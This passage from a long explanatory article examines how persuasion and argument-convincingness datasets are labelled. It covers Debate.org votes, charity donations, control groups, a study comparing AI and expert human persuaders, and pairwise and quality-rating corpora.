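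Debate.org recorded each voter separately, which solves that problem. Voters gave their stance before and after the debate and also judged which debater behaved better (1 point), had better spelling and grammar (1 point), made more convincing arguments (3 points) and used more reliable sources (2 points). The website declared the debater with more points the winner, but a researcher can instead count the debater who converted more voters as the winner.

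A debater can win points without changing a voter's mind. If Dana defends her bridge on the site, a voter who wants it demolished both before and after the debate may still think she made the better case and cited better sources, and so give her five of the seven points. In the data, the verdict on convincing arguments was the one most closely related to converting voters.

The stance "before" the debate is also less reliable than it sounds. In the same paper's example ballot, a voter recorded both stances after the debate, so the first is probably what the voter remembered, or wanted to remember, having thought.

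Durmus and Cardie then asked how much a vote depends on the voter. For debates on religion, such as those between an atheist and a Christian, they took voters who had changed their stance and predicted which debater had convinced them. Always guessing the side that won more often was right 56.1% of the time, and guessing the debater who shared the voter's religious position was right 65.4% of the time. For political debates, they predicted which debater would get more points from each voter, including voters who had not changed their minds. Predictions from shared political ideology were right 80.4% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the best set of features from the debaters' language.

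Voters who read the same debate disagreed, so no program that read only the text could have predicted more than 75.4% of the political votes correctly. About a quarter of these labels therefore depend on something outside the debate. *A Corpus for Modeling User and Language Effects in Argumentation* finds much the same for the overall winners of 1,635 debates, where predictions from facts about the debaters and voters were right 68.4% of the time and predictions from language 60.3%. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) addresses this by giving each audience member a position in the statistical model. It finds that these positions correspond to political affiliation, although some features of style appeal to everyone.

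Voters may have favored debaters on their own side partly because they could see the debaters' profiles. But they would probably also do so if they found familiar reasons more convincing, and the data don't show whether they voted out of loyalty or honest agreement.

### Donations

Donating money is harder than casting a vote. Wang and colleagues paired Mechanical Turk workers and randomly assigned one in each pair to be the persuader and the other the persuadee. The persuader tried to get the persuadee to donate part of their pay to Save the Children, and received persuasion tips with example sentences. The persuadee knew only that the conversation would be about a charity. After at least ten turns, both privately entered how much to donate. Of the 1,017 persuadees, 545 (54%) gave something.

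Because the donation box was private, the researchers could compare what people promised with what they did. In the 300 conversations they annotated closely, 236 persuadees agreed to donate. Afterwards 88 gave nothing, 22 gave less than promised and seven gave more. (The paper gives the 88 as 43% of the group, but 88 is 37% of 236.) A corpus that took its labels from the conversation alone would have counted those 88 as successes. Deltas also come from the conversation alone, with no later check.

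Wang and colleagues describe no control group that could donate without first talking to a persuader, so nobody knows how many of the 545 persuadees who donated (54%) would have given anyway. Nobody had the job of persuading the persuaders, yet 424 of them (42%) donated too. They aren't a fair comparison, because they had just spent ten turns praising the charity and some had offered to match the other person's gift. Still, their donations make it likely that a good part of the 545 would have given without being persuaded. Persuadees who scored higher on agreeableness and on caring for others were also more likely to give, and they had those traits before the conversation.

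### Why a change is not yet an effect

Ratings can also change for reasons other than the argument. Suppose a group rates a claim from 1 to 7, reads an argument for it and rates it again, and the average rises from 3.0 to 3.8. Part of that rise may come from answering the question the first time, which makes people think about it, or from readers who guess what the researcher hopes to find. Someone who gave an unusually low first answer by accident will also tend to give a higher one next time.

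To find out how much of the rise has nothing to do with the argument, the researcher gives an unrelated text to a second group, chosen at random from the same people. Their average goes from 3.0 to 3.3. The treatment effect is the difference between the two changes:

effect = (3.8 − 3.0) − (3.3 − 3.0) = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5

The estimated effect of the argument is therefore 0.5 points instead of 0.8. Random assignment matters because it makes the second group's change a good estimate of how much the first group would have changed without the argument. If the second group had volunteered for a different study, its ratings might have drifted by a different amount.

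The correction also affects comparisons between arguments. Suppose a second argument moves its readers from 3.0 to 3.5. The first argument is 1.6 times as persuasive by the raw changes (0.8 against 0.5), but 2.5 times as persuasive after subtracting the drift (0.5 against 0.2). The gap is 0.3 points either way, so a researcher needs the unrelated text to say how many times as persuasive one argument is, but not to say which is better or by how many points.

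Researchers studying conversations with AI use the same method. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked some participants to rate a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid" and then talk to a model about whether dogs are better than cats. Lukin and colleagues compared three kinds of text but describe no group that read something unrelated. Their results can therefore suggest that summaries moved people more than forum exchanges, but not how much of the movement any of the texts caused.

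### Which readers did the argument persuade?

An argument's effect can be estimated only for a group of readers. Each row in Anthropic's dataset has one reader's ratings before and after an argument, and subtracting the first from the second gives that reader's change. But nobody can observe what the same reader would have answered at that moment without the argument, so the row can't show how much of the change the argument caused.

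A small example shows why this matters for labels. Ten people read the argument, all starting at 3. Eight of them go up to 4 and two stay where they are, so the average is 3.8. In a comparison group of ten, three go up to 4 and seven stay, which gives 3.3. Leaving aside chance differences between the groups, about three of the first ten would also have moved without the argument. Here are two stories that fit these numbers equally well:

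| What happened to the ten readers | If the argument puts nobody off | If the argument puts two people off |
|---|---|---|
| Moved because of the argument | 5 | 7 |
| Moved, and would have moved anyway | 3 | 1 |
| Stayed, and would have stayed anyway | 2 | 0 |
| Stayed, but would have moved without the argument | 0 | 2 |

In both stories eight readers moved and the effect is 0.5, because winning seven readers and losing two gives the same net gain as winning five. But a corpus that labels all eight movers "persuaded by this argument" mislabels three of them in the first story and one in the second, and researchers can't tell from the data which ones. If they assume that the argument put nobody off, they can conclude that five of the eight moved because of it, but they still can't identify those five. That assumption seems reasonable for a polite presentation of evidence and much less so for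 Message C, the guilt trip.

A message can instead be labeled with its average effect on readers, as long as enough people have read it. If readers' changes have a standard deviation of about one point, an average from three readers could easily be off by 1.1 points in either direction, more than twice the effect in the example. Reducing that margin to a quarter of a point takes about 60 readers per argument, as well as a large comparison group. With fewer readers, researchers can pool many arguments and estimate the effect of the whole collection, but they can't tell which arguments worked. An effect measured on one audience may not hold for another, as the votes on Debate.org suggest.

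An accurate average can also describe almost nobody. Moore and colleagues had participants rate a claim from 0 to 100 after every message in a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-5, which argued against their initial opinion. A clustering program sorted 84 of them into two groups. The 44 people in one group ended an average of about 4 points closer to the model's side. The 40 in the other shifted a lot early on, then partly moved back, and ended about 44 points closer. The average over all 84 is about 23 points, which fits neither group. Clustering programs find groups in almost any data, so there may not be two distinct kinds of people, but the changes still varied widely. Rating after every message also shows when an opinion moved, which one rating before and one after can't show. It still doesn't show what people would have thought without the messages, and answering the same question five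 or six times may itself affect the answers.

### AI against expert persuaders

The most thorough recent measurement of persuasion combines most of these methods. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a June preprint since revised, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The researchers, most of them at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran the experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 and published the plan for each one beforehand.

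In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on three scales from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. A program then assigned each participant at random to an AI model, a human persuader, or a chat with GPT-4o about a neutral topic. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and then participants rated the proposal again.

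To estimate the effects, the researchers used a statistical model of this form:

rating after = rating before + issue + type of partner + number of earlier conversations + individual persuader + individual participant

The treatment effect is the term for the type of partner, measured against the neutral chat. The model compares people who started from similar ratings instead of subtracting the first rating from the second. When the groups start with similar average ratings, as in the 3.0 example, both methods give about the same answer. The last two terms account for some persuaders being better than others and for many participants taking part more than once.

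| Human persuaders | Effect, in points out of 100 | How much more the AI achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's own effect was about 13 points. (The last row compares the debaters only with the AI in their own experiment, where the AI did slightly better.) The researchers tried to give the debaters every advantage. All had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their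 old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their results improved too little to distinguish from chance.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to the debaters' pace and length. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the types of persuader, the number of factual claims predicted the persuasive effect very closely. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, and participants were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false.

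A corpus of labelled conversations can't easily produce this sort of result. A reader of the transcripts would notice that the winning side wrote more, as Tan and colleagues found on ChangeMyView, but only an experiment that changes speed and length can show that they make a difference. The test can't entirely separate the effects of speed and length, because the researchers changed both at once.

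The AI's lead over human persuaders also varied with the audience. It was 8.7 points among participants who started out fairly sceptical of the proposal and 3.7 points among those who started out fairly favourable. Lukin and colleagues found that people with extreme views moved less, but here part of the difference may be that participants who already agreed had less room to move up the scale.

Of the participants who opposed a proposal and then talked to an AI, 48% ended up supporting it, against 24–34% for the various human persuaders. Some of those who talked to the AI would presumably have switched after an unrelated chat, so the AI can't have caused all of that change. Its lead of about 16.5 points over human persuaders is better evidence of an effect, because participants were randomly assigned to persuaders.

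The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children, the same charity as in Persuasion for Good. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to explain what a donation achieves in practice. After the conversation, each of the 2,888 participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Of these, 341 had only had a neutral chat, a comparison missing from Persuasion for Good.

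People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than those who had the neutral chat, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is less certain than the 14.7 pence difference, because it is calculated by dividing by the canvassers' effect, which is small and could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The sum at stake was also small, a £1 bonus that participants had only just received.

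In September 2026 the researchers went back to their participants, and 2,782 people rated the same proposals again after five to ten months. Among them the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. Participants in the donation experiment got another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave. This follow-up was not part of the original plan. Its results are a warning for anyone using such labels, since a row marked "persuaded" on the day would usually have been out of date within a year.

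Hackenburg and colleagues have released their measurements and 24 example conversations, but not the other transcripts. Many of the conversations contain personal data, and the UK AI Security Institute does not allow its transcripts to be shared with outsiders. The researchers also point out that transcripts labelled with how much they changed people's opinions could help someone train a more persuasive model.

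## Judged convincingness: asking readers which argument is stronger

Measuring how much an argument changes people's opinions can require dozens of readers and a comparison group. A reader can judge which of two arguments is more convincing in about a minute, without needing to hold an opinion on the subject or change one. Argument researchers have collected tens of thousands of these judgments. The grades in OpenAI's ChangeMyView test were similar.

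### Two arguments from the same side

Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, built UKPConvArg, a corpus that later researchers have used as a benchmark. They collected short arguments from two debate websites on 16 questions, such as whether schools should make physical education compulsory, and treated each side of a question as a separate topic. For each of the 32 topics, they drew 25 to 35 arguments of 10 to 110 words and paired each one with all the others, which produced 16,927 pairs in total.

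Both arguments in a pair take the same side, because a worker who supports compulsory physical education might otherwise choose the argument for it even if it was weaker. People find it hard to set aside their beliefs on some topics, such as abortion and religion.

Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each pair. They could choose either argument or call the two equally convincing, and they had to give a reason in 30 to 140 characters. The researchers told them to be objective and not to judge whether the proposition was true or state their own position. About 3,900 workers took part, at a total cost of $5,520, or about 33 cents a pair.

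One pair contains two arguments for compulsory physical education. The first is that 112,000 people had already died in 2011 from lack of exercise. The second is that some children, especially those with rich parents, understand nothing else. Four of the five workers preferred the first. One praised its statistics, two liked that it dealt with health, and one found the second harsh. The fifth called them equal because neither cited evidence.

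The figure of 112,000 had no source, and the task gave the workers no reason to look it up. They would probably have found Message B, with its invented inspection report, convincing too.

Workers could also record their own view of a topic. Two-thirds had no view, 20% agreed with the side the arguments took, and 14% opposed it. Habernal and Gurevych take this as a sign that the workers had no systematic bias. It also means that few of the workers were opponents whom an argument could convert.

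### Unreliable workers and circular answers

A majority vote among five workers gives a careless worker as much say as a careful one. Habernal and Gurevych instead used MACE, a program that estimates both the correct answers and each worker's reliability. It assumes that every worker answers some questions properly and guesses on the others. Without an answer key, it finds the most likely answers, checks how often each worker gave them, gives more weight to the workers who did so often, and repeats until the estimates settle. However, MACE can't distinguish a careful worker with unusual taste from a careless one.

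The researchers discarded the 5% of pairs for which the MACE label was least certain, which left 16,081 pairs. They also read the workers' written reasons and rejected 1,161 answers from workers who pasted the same reason repeatedly, copied the arguments, wrote nonsense or argued for their own opinion.

Answers about different pairs can also contradict one another. If readers prefer one argument to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, no ranking fits all three answers. To remove these loops, Habernal and Gurevych first gave each pair a weight:

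weight = σ(S − 10 × D)

S is the sum of the reliability scores of the workers who gave the chosen answer, and D is the sum for those who gave a different one. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If all five workers have a score of 0.8 and agree, the weight is σ(4), or about 0.98. If one of them disagrees, the weight falls to σ(3.2 − 8), or about 0.01, which moves the pair from the front of the queue to the back.

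The researchers then added the pairs to a diagram one at a time, heaviest first, and discarded any pair that would complete a loop. An average topic began with 529 pairs. MACE removed 26, and another 103 were ties. Of the remaining 400, only 35 completed a loop. That number rose to 60 when they added the lightest pairs first, so some of the loops probably come from unreliable answers rather than from circular preferences among readers.

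This supports the idea that readers can rank arguments by convincingness. But the cleaned corpus, UKPConvArgStrict, is consistent partly because the cleaning removed ties, doubtful answers and contradictions. That left 11,650 of the original 16,927 pairs, so programs tested on this corpus are tested on the easier cases.

### From wins to scores

Researchers often want a score for each argument as well as a list of wins. Habernal and Gurevych scored 1,052 arguments using PageRank, the method Google's founders devised to rank web pages by the links that point to them. Each comparison becomes a link from the winner to the loser. Losing often raises an argument's PageRank, especially when it loses to arguments that also lose often, so a high PageRank means a weak argument.

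PageRank gives an order but no forecast of how often one argument would beat another. The Bradley–Terry model gives both. Simpson and Gurevych (2018), in *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning*, describe it as one of two well-established ways to turn pairwise choices into scores. It gives arguments A and B the strengths a and b, and the probability that a reader prefers A is:

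P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Here A, B and C are any three arguments, not the messages to Dana. Suppose readers prefer A to B three times in four, and B to C three times in four. The odds are 3 to 1 in each case. Under the model, odds multiply along the chain, so the odds of A against C are 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, and A should win nine times in ten. The strengths give the same result. If c is 0, then b is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10, and a is twice that, about 2.20. The formula gives e^2.20 / (e^2.20 + e^0) = 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9.

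The other established method, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, assumes that readers' impressions of an argument follow a bell curve around its true strength. It predicts 91% for the same example, so the choice of method makes little difference here.

Either prediction can fail. If readers prefer A to C only six times in ten, no choice of strengths for the three arguments reproduces all the results, and the model can only approximate them. Such results might occur if readers compare A with B on evidence but A with C on tone.

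A more basic limit is that the probabilities depend only on the differences between strengths, so adding 5 to every strength changes none of them. A score therefore compares an argument with others on its topic but doesn't measure whether any of them would change a reader's mind. The strongest of 30 weak arguments for keeping Dana's bridge would still get the highest score.

Readers don't have to compare every pair of arguments. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) uses a corpus of 1,271 arguments on 20 topics. Judging every pair within those topics would take roughly 40,000 comparisons, but the corpus's creators used 13,952.

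### What the question asks

Simpson and Gurevych argue that people find it easier to choose between two items than to give a number, and that choosing avoids the problem of some raters scoring more generously than others. But the meaning of a choice still depends on the question raters were asked, and researchers have asked several different ones.

IBM researchers built three of the larger corpora in connection with Project Debater, a system that takes part in live debates. *Are You Convinced?* (Gleize, Shnarch and colleagues, 2019) asked readers to choose between two sentences of evidence from Wikipedia. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (Toledo, Gretz and colleagues, 2019) used 6,257 arguments that debate-club members and other volunteers wrote for it, and asked readers about them both singly and in pairs. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues,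 2019) repeated the single-argument question for 30,497 arguments on 71 topics.

| Corpus | What readers see | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| UKP pairs (Habernal and Gurevych) | Two arguments for the same side | Which is more convincing, or whether they are equal |
| IBM evidence pairs (Gleize and colleagues) | Two pieces of evidence, for the same side or opposite sides | Which they would rather use in a conversation, and which is more convincing |
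| IBM argument pairs (Toledo and colleagues) | Two arguments for the same side | Which one most people would prefer |
| IBM rankings (Toledo and colleagues; Gretz and colleagues) | One argument | Whether they would recommend it to a friend preparing a speech, whatever their own opinion |

The UKP question doesn't specify who is supposed to be convinced. *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a study of 155 students and 100 members of the public, finds that most people had more than one person or group in mind when they judged a message, and that these audiences varied with the message and the judge. Two workers who disagree about a pair may therefore be thinking of different audiences.

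Gleize and colleagues asked labellers to choose between two pieces of evidence as if they were speakers who could use only one. In 2,622 of the 5,697 pairs, the two pieces support opposite sides. One pair sets a California court's decision to strike down a ban on gay marriage against a Senate candidate's pledge to support a constitutional amendment banning it. Someone who favours gay marriage would presumably rather use the first, regardless of which is stronger. Habernal and Gurevych avoided this bias by pairing arguments from the same side. The task was also hard. The researchers checked the labellers' work by planting pairs in which one sentence was not proper evidence, and the labellers who passed these checks still chose the real evidence only 73% of the time on average.

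Toledo and colleagues asked readers which argument most people would prefer, so the readers' answers were guesses about other people. A reader can guess correctly and still find the other argument stronger.

Readers who answer the question about a friend's speech are acting as advisers. The friend has to use the argument "as is", so spelling and phrasing count. In Gretz and colleagues' corpus, "we should subsidize student loans for reach excelent education" scored 0.05 out of 1, though it also gives very little reason for the policy. A convincing argument can still be useless in someone else's speech. "My son crosses that bridge every morning" might move Dana's neighbours, but a friend without a son couldn't say it.

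Toledo and colleagues tested how well their two questions agree. They scored each argument by the share of readers who would recommend it, then picked pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.2. When readers compared the two arguments directly, most preferred the higher-scoring one in 75% of pairs, and in 84% of those where the scores differed by more than 0.5. The wording of the questions can't explain all of the mismatches, because the scores are also noisy. When the researchers split an argument's readers into two groups, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.53. Still, using the recommendation scores to predict which argument most people would prefer would give the wrong answer for one pair in four, even with the closest pairs already excluded.

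An argument's score also depends on how readers' answers are combined. Gretz and colleagues had ten yes-or-no answers for each argument and compared several ways of turning them into a score. One is a weighted average, which divides the total reliability of the readers who said yes by the total reliability of all the readers. If six readers with a reliability of 0.1 say yes and four with a reliability of 0.2 say no, the plain share of yes answers is 0.60, but the weighted average is 0.6 / 1.4, or 0.43. Another method, MACE, assumes that the question has a right answer, so it pushes most scores towards 0 or 1. The weighted average and MACE disagreed about which argument was better in about 20% of pairs. When readers compared a sample of those pairs directly, they agreed with MACE 55% of the time, so neither method was clearly better.

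To find out what the scores reflect, three experts rated 100 of the arguments on ten aspects of argument quality. The top and bottom fifths differed most in how relevant the argument was to settling the issue and how effectively it persuaded. Gretz and colleagues left out emotional appeal and credibility, among other aspects, so their analysis can't show how much those contribute to a recommendation.

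Length predicts the winner much better in some of these corpora than in others. Gleize and colleagues report that always choosing the longer argument is right for 77% of the pairs in UKPConvArgStrict, while Habernal and Gurevych's two trained programs were right for 76% and 78%. In their written reasons, workers most often credited the winner with more details, facts or examples, which may explain why longer arguments tended to win. Length is as ambiguous a signal here as it was on ChangeMyView. The IBM researchers paired texts of similar length, and the longer one won only 55% of Toledo and colleagues' pairs.

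Readers' answers to all of these questions rarely form loops, in which argument A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Toledo and colleagues found no loop in 96.2% of the 892 groups of three arguments they could check, and Gleize and colleagues found none in 99% of 1,899. Coin tosses would give 75%. But consistent answers about which argument readers would recommend may not show which one would change anybody's mind.

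### Does a convincing message persuade?

People who design health campaigns often ask a small group to rate several messages and then use the one with the highest rating. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between two messages that had both ratings and a measure of actual persuasion. The higher-rated message was also the more persuasive one in 58% of cases, which he could not distinguish from chance. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 66%.

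*The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, which pools 40 results, is more encouraging. It reports a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people think a message is and their attitude towards what it recommends. The Debate.org votes fit this, since voters' judgments of which debater was more convincing were closely related to whether they changed sides.

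Both findings can be true because the correlation compares people, whereas anyone choosing a message needs to compare messages. Suppose three people read message P and three others read message Q. Each person rates the message they read out of 10, and a researcher records how many points their opinion moves.

| | First reader | Second reader | Third reader | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: rating | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
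| P: change in opinion | 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Q: rating | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Q: change in opinion | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

Across the six readers, the correlation between rating and change is 0.92, so the ratings are a good guide to which readers moved most. But P has the higher average rating and Q moved its readers further, so a campaign that relied on the ratings would choose the less persuasive message. This could easily happen in practice. People who already like a cause may rate any message for it highly and also warm to it more after reading, which creates a strong correlation between readers even if the ratings don't show which message is more persuasive.

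The best evidence in favour of ratings comes from a randomized trial of advertisements against vaping, which Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024) report in *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*. According to *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, a study of targeted political advertising, the advertisements that participants found more persuasive at the start made them less susceptible to vaping much later. The political advertising study measures persuasiveness by ratings itself, so its own findings depend on ratings being valid. The trial shows that ratings can work, but it concerns only one subject, and O'Keefe's 151 comparisons suggest that they often don't.

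Part of the trouble may be that competing messages often differ little in persuasiveness. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that writers face, such as whether to tell a story or to mention the other side's case. The typical effect on persuasiveness was a correlation of about 0.10, which accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in the outcome. When two messages are that close, the less persuasive one will sometimes do better in an experiment by chance, and even perfect ratings would then look wrong. The gap between an AI and a person can be much larger, as it was in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Ratings might detect a gap of that size more reliably, though O'Keefe and Hoeken's figure can't show whether they do.

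Asking people for their own opinion seems to be a better substitute for watching what they do than asking them to rate a message. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* draws on 317 studies that compared versions of a message, and finds that differences in the versions' effects on attitudes and intentions closely match differences in their effects on behaviour. Measuring an effect on attitudes requires comparing groups, so it takes more work than collecting ratings, but the question each reader answers is just as short.

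Studies of AI have often relied on readers' ratings, which are easier to collect than evidence of opinion change. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes experiments in which readers rated vaccination messages from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, above official American ones. It warns that readers can rate a message as very persuasive without changing their own position. It also cites a study in which telling people that an AI had written some advice lowered their opinion of its competence but not their willingness to follow it. Ratings can therefore overstate or understate a message's influence.

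### What emotion does to the judgment

A convincingness judgment could reflect the reasons in an argument, the feelings it arouses, or both. Lukin and colleagues compared emotional arguments with factual ones, but this comparison can't separate the effects of reasons and feelings because the arguments also differ in content. Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, kept the content nearly constant by having GPT-4o rewrite each argument.

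They started with 250 pairs of English and German arguments, many from parliamentary debates. Both arguments in a pair took the same side, but one was emotional and the other was plain. GPT-4o wrote a calmer version of the emotional argument and a more emotional version of the plain one. Readers then made four comparisons. They compared the two originals, the calmer version with the plain original, the emotional original with the more emotional version of the plain argument, and the two rewritten versions. If the emotional argument won at first but lost after GPT-4o toned it down, Chen and Eger counted this as a case where emotion had helped. They never asked readers to compare an argument with its own rewrite, because readers might have answered according to their beliefs about whether emotion should count.

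In more than half of the cases, changing the emotional intensity did not change which argument readers found more convincing. When it did, stronger emotion helped more often than it hurt, particularly in political debates. Some of the changes are probably inconsistency, since people don't always answer the same question the same way twice. The rewriting seems to have preserved the arguments' content, as intended. Readers rated a sample of 50 rewritten arguments an average of 4.5 out of 5 for similarity of content, where 4 meant the same claims with minor differences in detail.

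Readers sometimes judge an argument more convincing because of its emotional force, even when its reasons have barely changed. Whether that is a flaw in the label depends on the case. Fear that a bridge will collapse is a sensible response to corroded supports, and leaving that fear out does not necessarily make an argument better. The label records only which argument readers chose, not whether the emotion was warranted.

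### Language models as judges

Even at 33 cents a pair, human judgments become expensive when a company wants to test every version of a model, so researchers have tried using language models as judges. Ocampo and colleagues gave 12 models the pairs of arguments from the corpus of 1,271. For each pair, the models judged which argument had better logic, which was more persuasive and which did more to help settle the issue. Each model judged every pair three times, and the researchers took the majority answer. They then used Bradley–Terry to turn the answers into rankings and compared those with rankings from human choices.

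The best model, a version of Meta's Llama with about 70 billion parameters, reached a kappa of 0.493 with the human choices. The rankings also agreed moderately, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.48 depending on the measure. The models' answers were stable, with at most 7.75% changing when a run was repeated.

It is hard to tell whether 0.493 is good, because only one crowd worker judged each pair and nobody knows how often a second worker would have agreed. In the IBM corpora, the average kappa between two human readers was 0.42 for argument pairs and 0.33 for evidence pairs. Those figures come from other texts and other questions, but they suggest that a model at 0.493 may already agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. However, 0.493 is the highest of many results, since the researchers tried 12 models with three kinds of prompt each, one of which included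 examples that people had already judged on the same topic.

Human judges can produce a stable ranking even when they often disagree about particular pairs. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) ranks 22 participants in dialogues by asking crowd workers which of two was more persuasive. Agreement between the workers was low (alpha = 0.188), but the overall rankings were highly stable. The paper also ranks the participants by whether they won under formal rules of argument, and treats this logical success as a separate measure from persuasiveness to readers. A language model that matched the human ranking would therefore be a reasonable tool for judging which system readers find more persuasive overall, but much less reliable for labelling a particular reply.

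Chen and Eger gave their task to 11 language models. The models broadly reproduced the human pattern, in which emotion usually makes no difference and otherwise tends to make an argument more convincing, but they did poorly at predicting how emotion would affect individual judgments.

Some researchers already use these judges to choose individual replies, as the Zurich team's system did on ChangeMyView. Posters never saw the drafts the judge rejected, so the experiment can't show whether the judge picked more persuasive replies than a random choice would have.

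## Argument quality as a standard: cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness

A reader who calls an argument strong may mean that it wins people over or that it deserves to. The rhetoric theorists Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca pointed out this ambiguity in 1958. Convincingness judgments leave it unresolved because nobody tells raters which meaning to use. Quality labels are meant to resolve it by giving raters a written standard.

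### Three dimensions

Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, surveyed theories of argument from Aristotle onwards and combined them into a taxonomy. Its three main dimensions come from logic, rhetoric and dialectic (the study of how people resolve disagreements). Romberg and colleagues call it the taxonomy researchers use most often.

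| Dimension | What an argument needs | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency | Premises that are worth believing, bear on the conclusion and together give enough support for it | Acceptability, relevance and sufficiency of the premises |
| Effectiveness | To persuade the audience, or strengthen its agreement | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness, arrangement |
| Reasonableness | To help settle the issue in a way the audience can accept | Acceptability, relevance and sufficiency within the wider debate |

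A cogent argument about Dana's bridge might be that buses should stay off it because a bus needs at least three sound supports and inspectors have found only two. An argument from one rusty bolt would have a relevant premise but not a sufficient one. "My son crosses that bridge every morning" may be effective because it could persuade the neighbours to close the bridge, even though it contains no information about the bridge's condition. A reasonable contribution might admit that closing the bridge would add 20 minutes to the school run and propose a temporary crossing, which answers an obvious objection and brings the town closer to a decision.

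Only effectiveness is about persuading. Reasonableness also depends on the audience, but the audience only has to accept that the arguments deserve consideration and are properly stated, and can still reject the conclusion. Effectiveness is also broader than the opinion change marked by a delta, since an argument can be effective by strengthening an opinion the audience already holds.

Wachsmuth and colleagues left convincingness out of the taxonomy because it is so close to effectiveness. They treat the ChangeMyView deltas as a measure of effectiveness and conclude that Habernal and Gurevych's pairwise judgments also reflect it. So a corpus of quality labels usually includes one that resembles a convincingness judgment. Experts who rate an argument's effectiveness are estimating how an audience would respond, without observing its response.

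### The Dagstuhl corpus

To test the taxonomy, Wachsmuth and colleagues took 320 arguments from Habernal and Gurevych's collection, ten for each side of 16 issues. Of each ten, five were the arguments that crowd workers had ranked most convincing and five had ranked lower. Three experts from two universities and a company agreed that 304 of the texts were arguments. They scored these from 1 to 3 on 15 dimensions: the 11 parts in the table, the three main dimensions and overall quality. The corpus is named after a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany.

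The experts found it hard to agree. In a trial on 20 online comments, alpha among seven of the researchers was no higher than 0.22 on any dimension, so the team rewrote its guidelines. In the finished corpus, alpha ranges from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. These figures are for only the two experts who agreed most on each dimension, yet all fall well below the 0.67 that researchers usually want for tentative conclusions.

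Wachsmuth and colleagues are more optimistic, because at least two of the three experts gave the same score between 87.5% and 98% of the time, depending on the dimension. But there were only three possible scores, so at least two of three people scoring at random would agree about 78% of the time.

The three experts could disagree widely, as they did on one argument for banning plastic water bottles. Its author complains that the bottles pollute the land, hold nothing but filtered tap water and earn companies a profit of 1000%, but would allow them in emergencies such as Hurricane Katrina. The experts scored its effectiveness 3, 2 and 1. In such cases the corpus records a 2, the same score it records when all three experts give a 2.

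Scores on different dimensions are also correlated. Effectiveness has a correlation of 0.81 with cogency but only 0.31 with emotional appeal. Well-reasoned arguments may really be more persuasive, or experts may find good reasoning persuasive and assume that other people do. We can't tell which from the corpus, because it contains no record of anyone changing their mind. Wachsmuth and colleagues warn against reading too much into the low correlation for emotional appeal, because 235 of the 304 arguments got the middle score on that dimension and many didn't use emotion at all.

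### GAQCorpus

Three hundred arguments are too few to train most software, so *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (Lauscher, Ng and colleagues, 2020) applied the taxonomy to 5,285 texts. The resulting GAQCorpus has 2,100 posts from debate forums, 2,085 replies from Yahoo! Answers and 1,100 restaurant reviews from Yelp. The reviews count as arguments because the text supports the star rating. Many of the debate posts come from ChangeMyView, but they are opening posts rather than replies, so their quality scores can't be compared with deltas.

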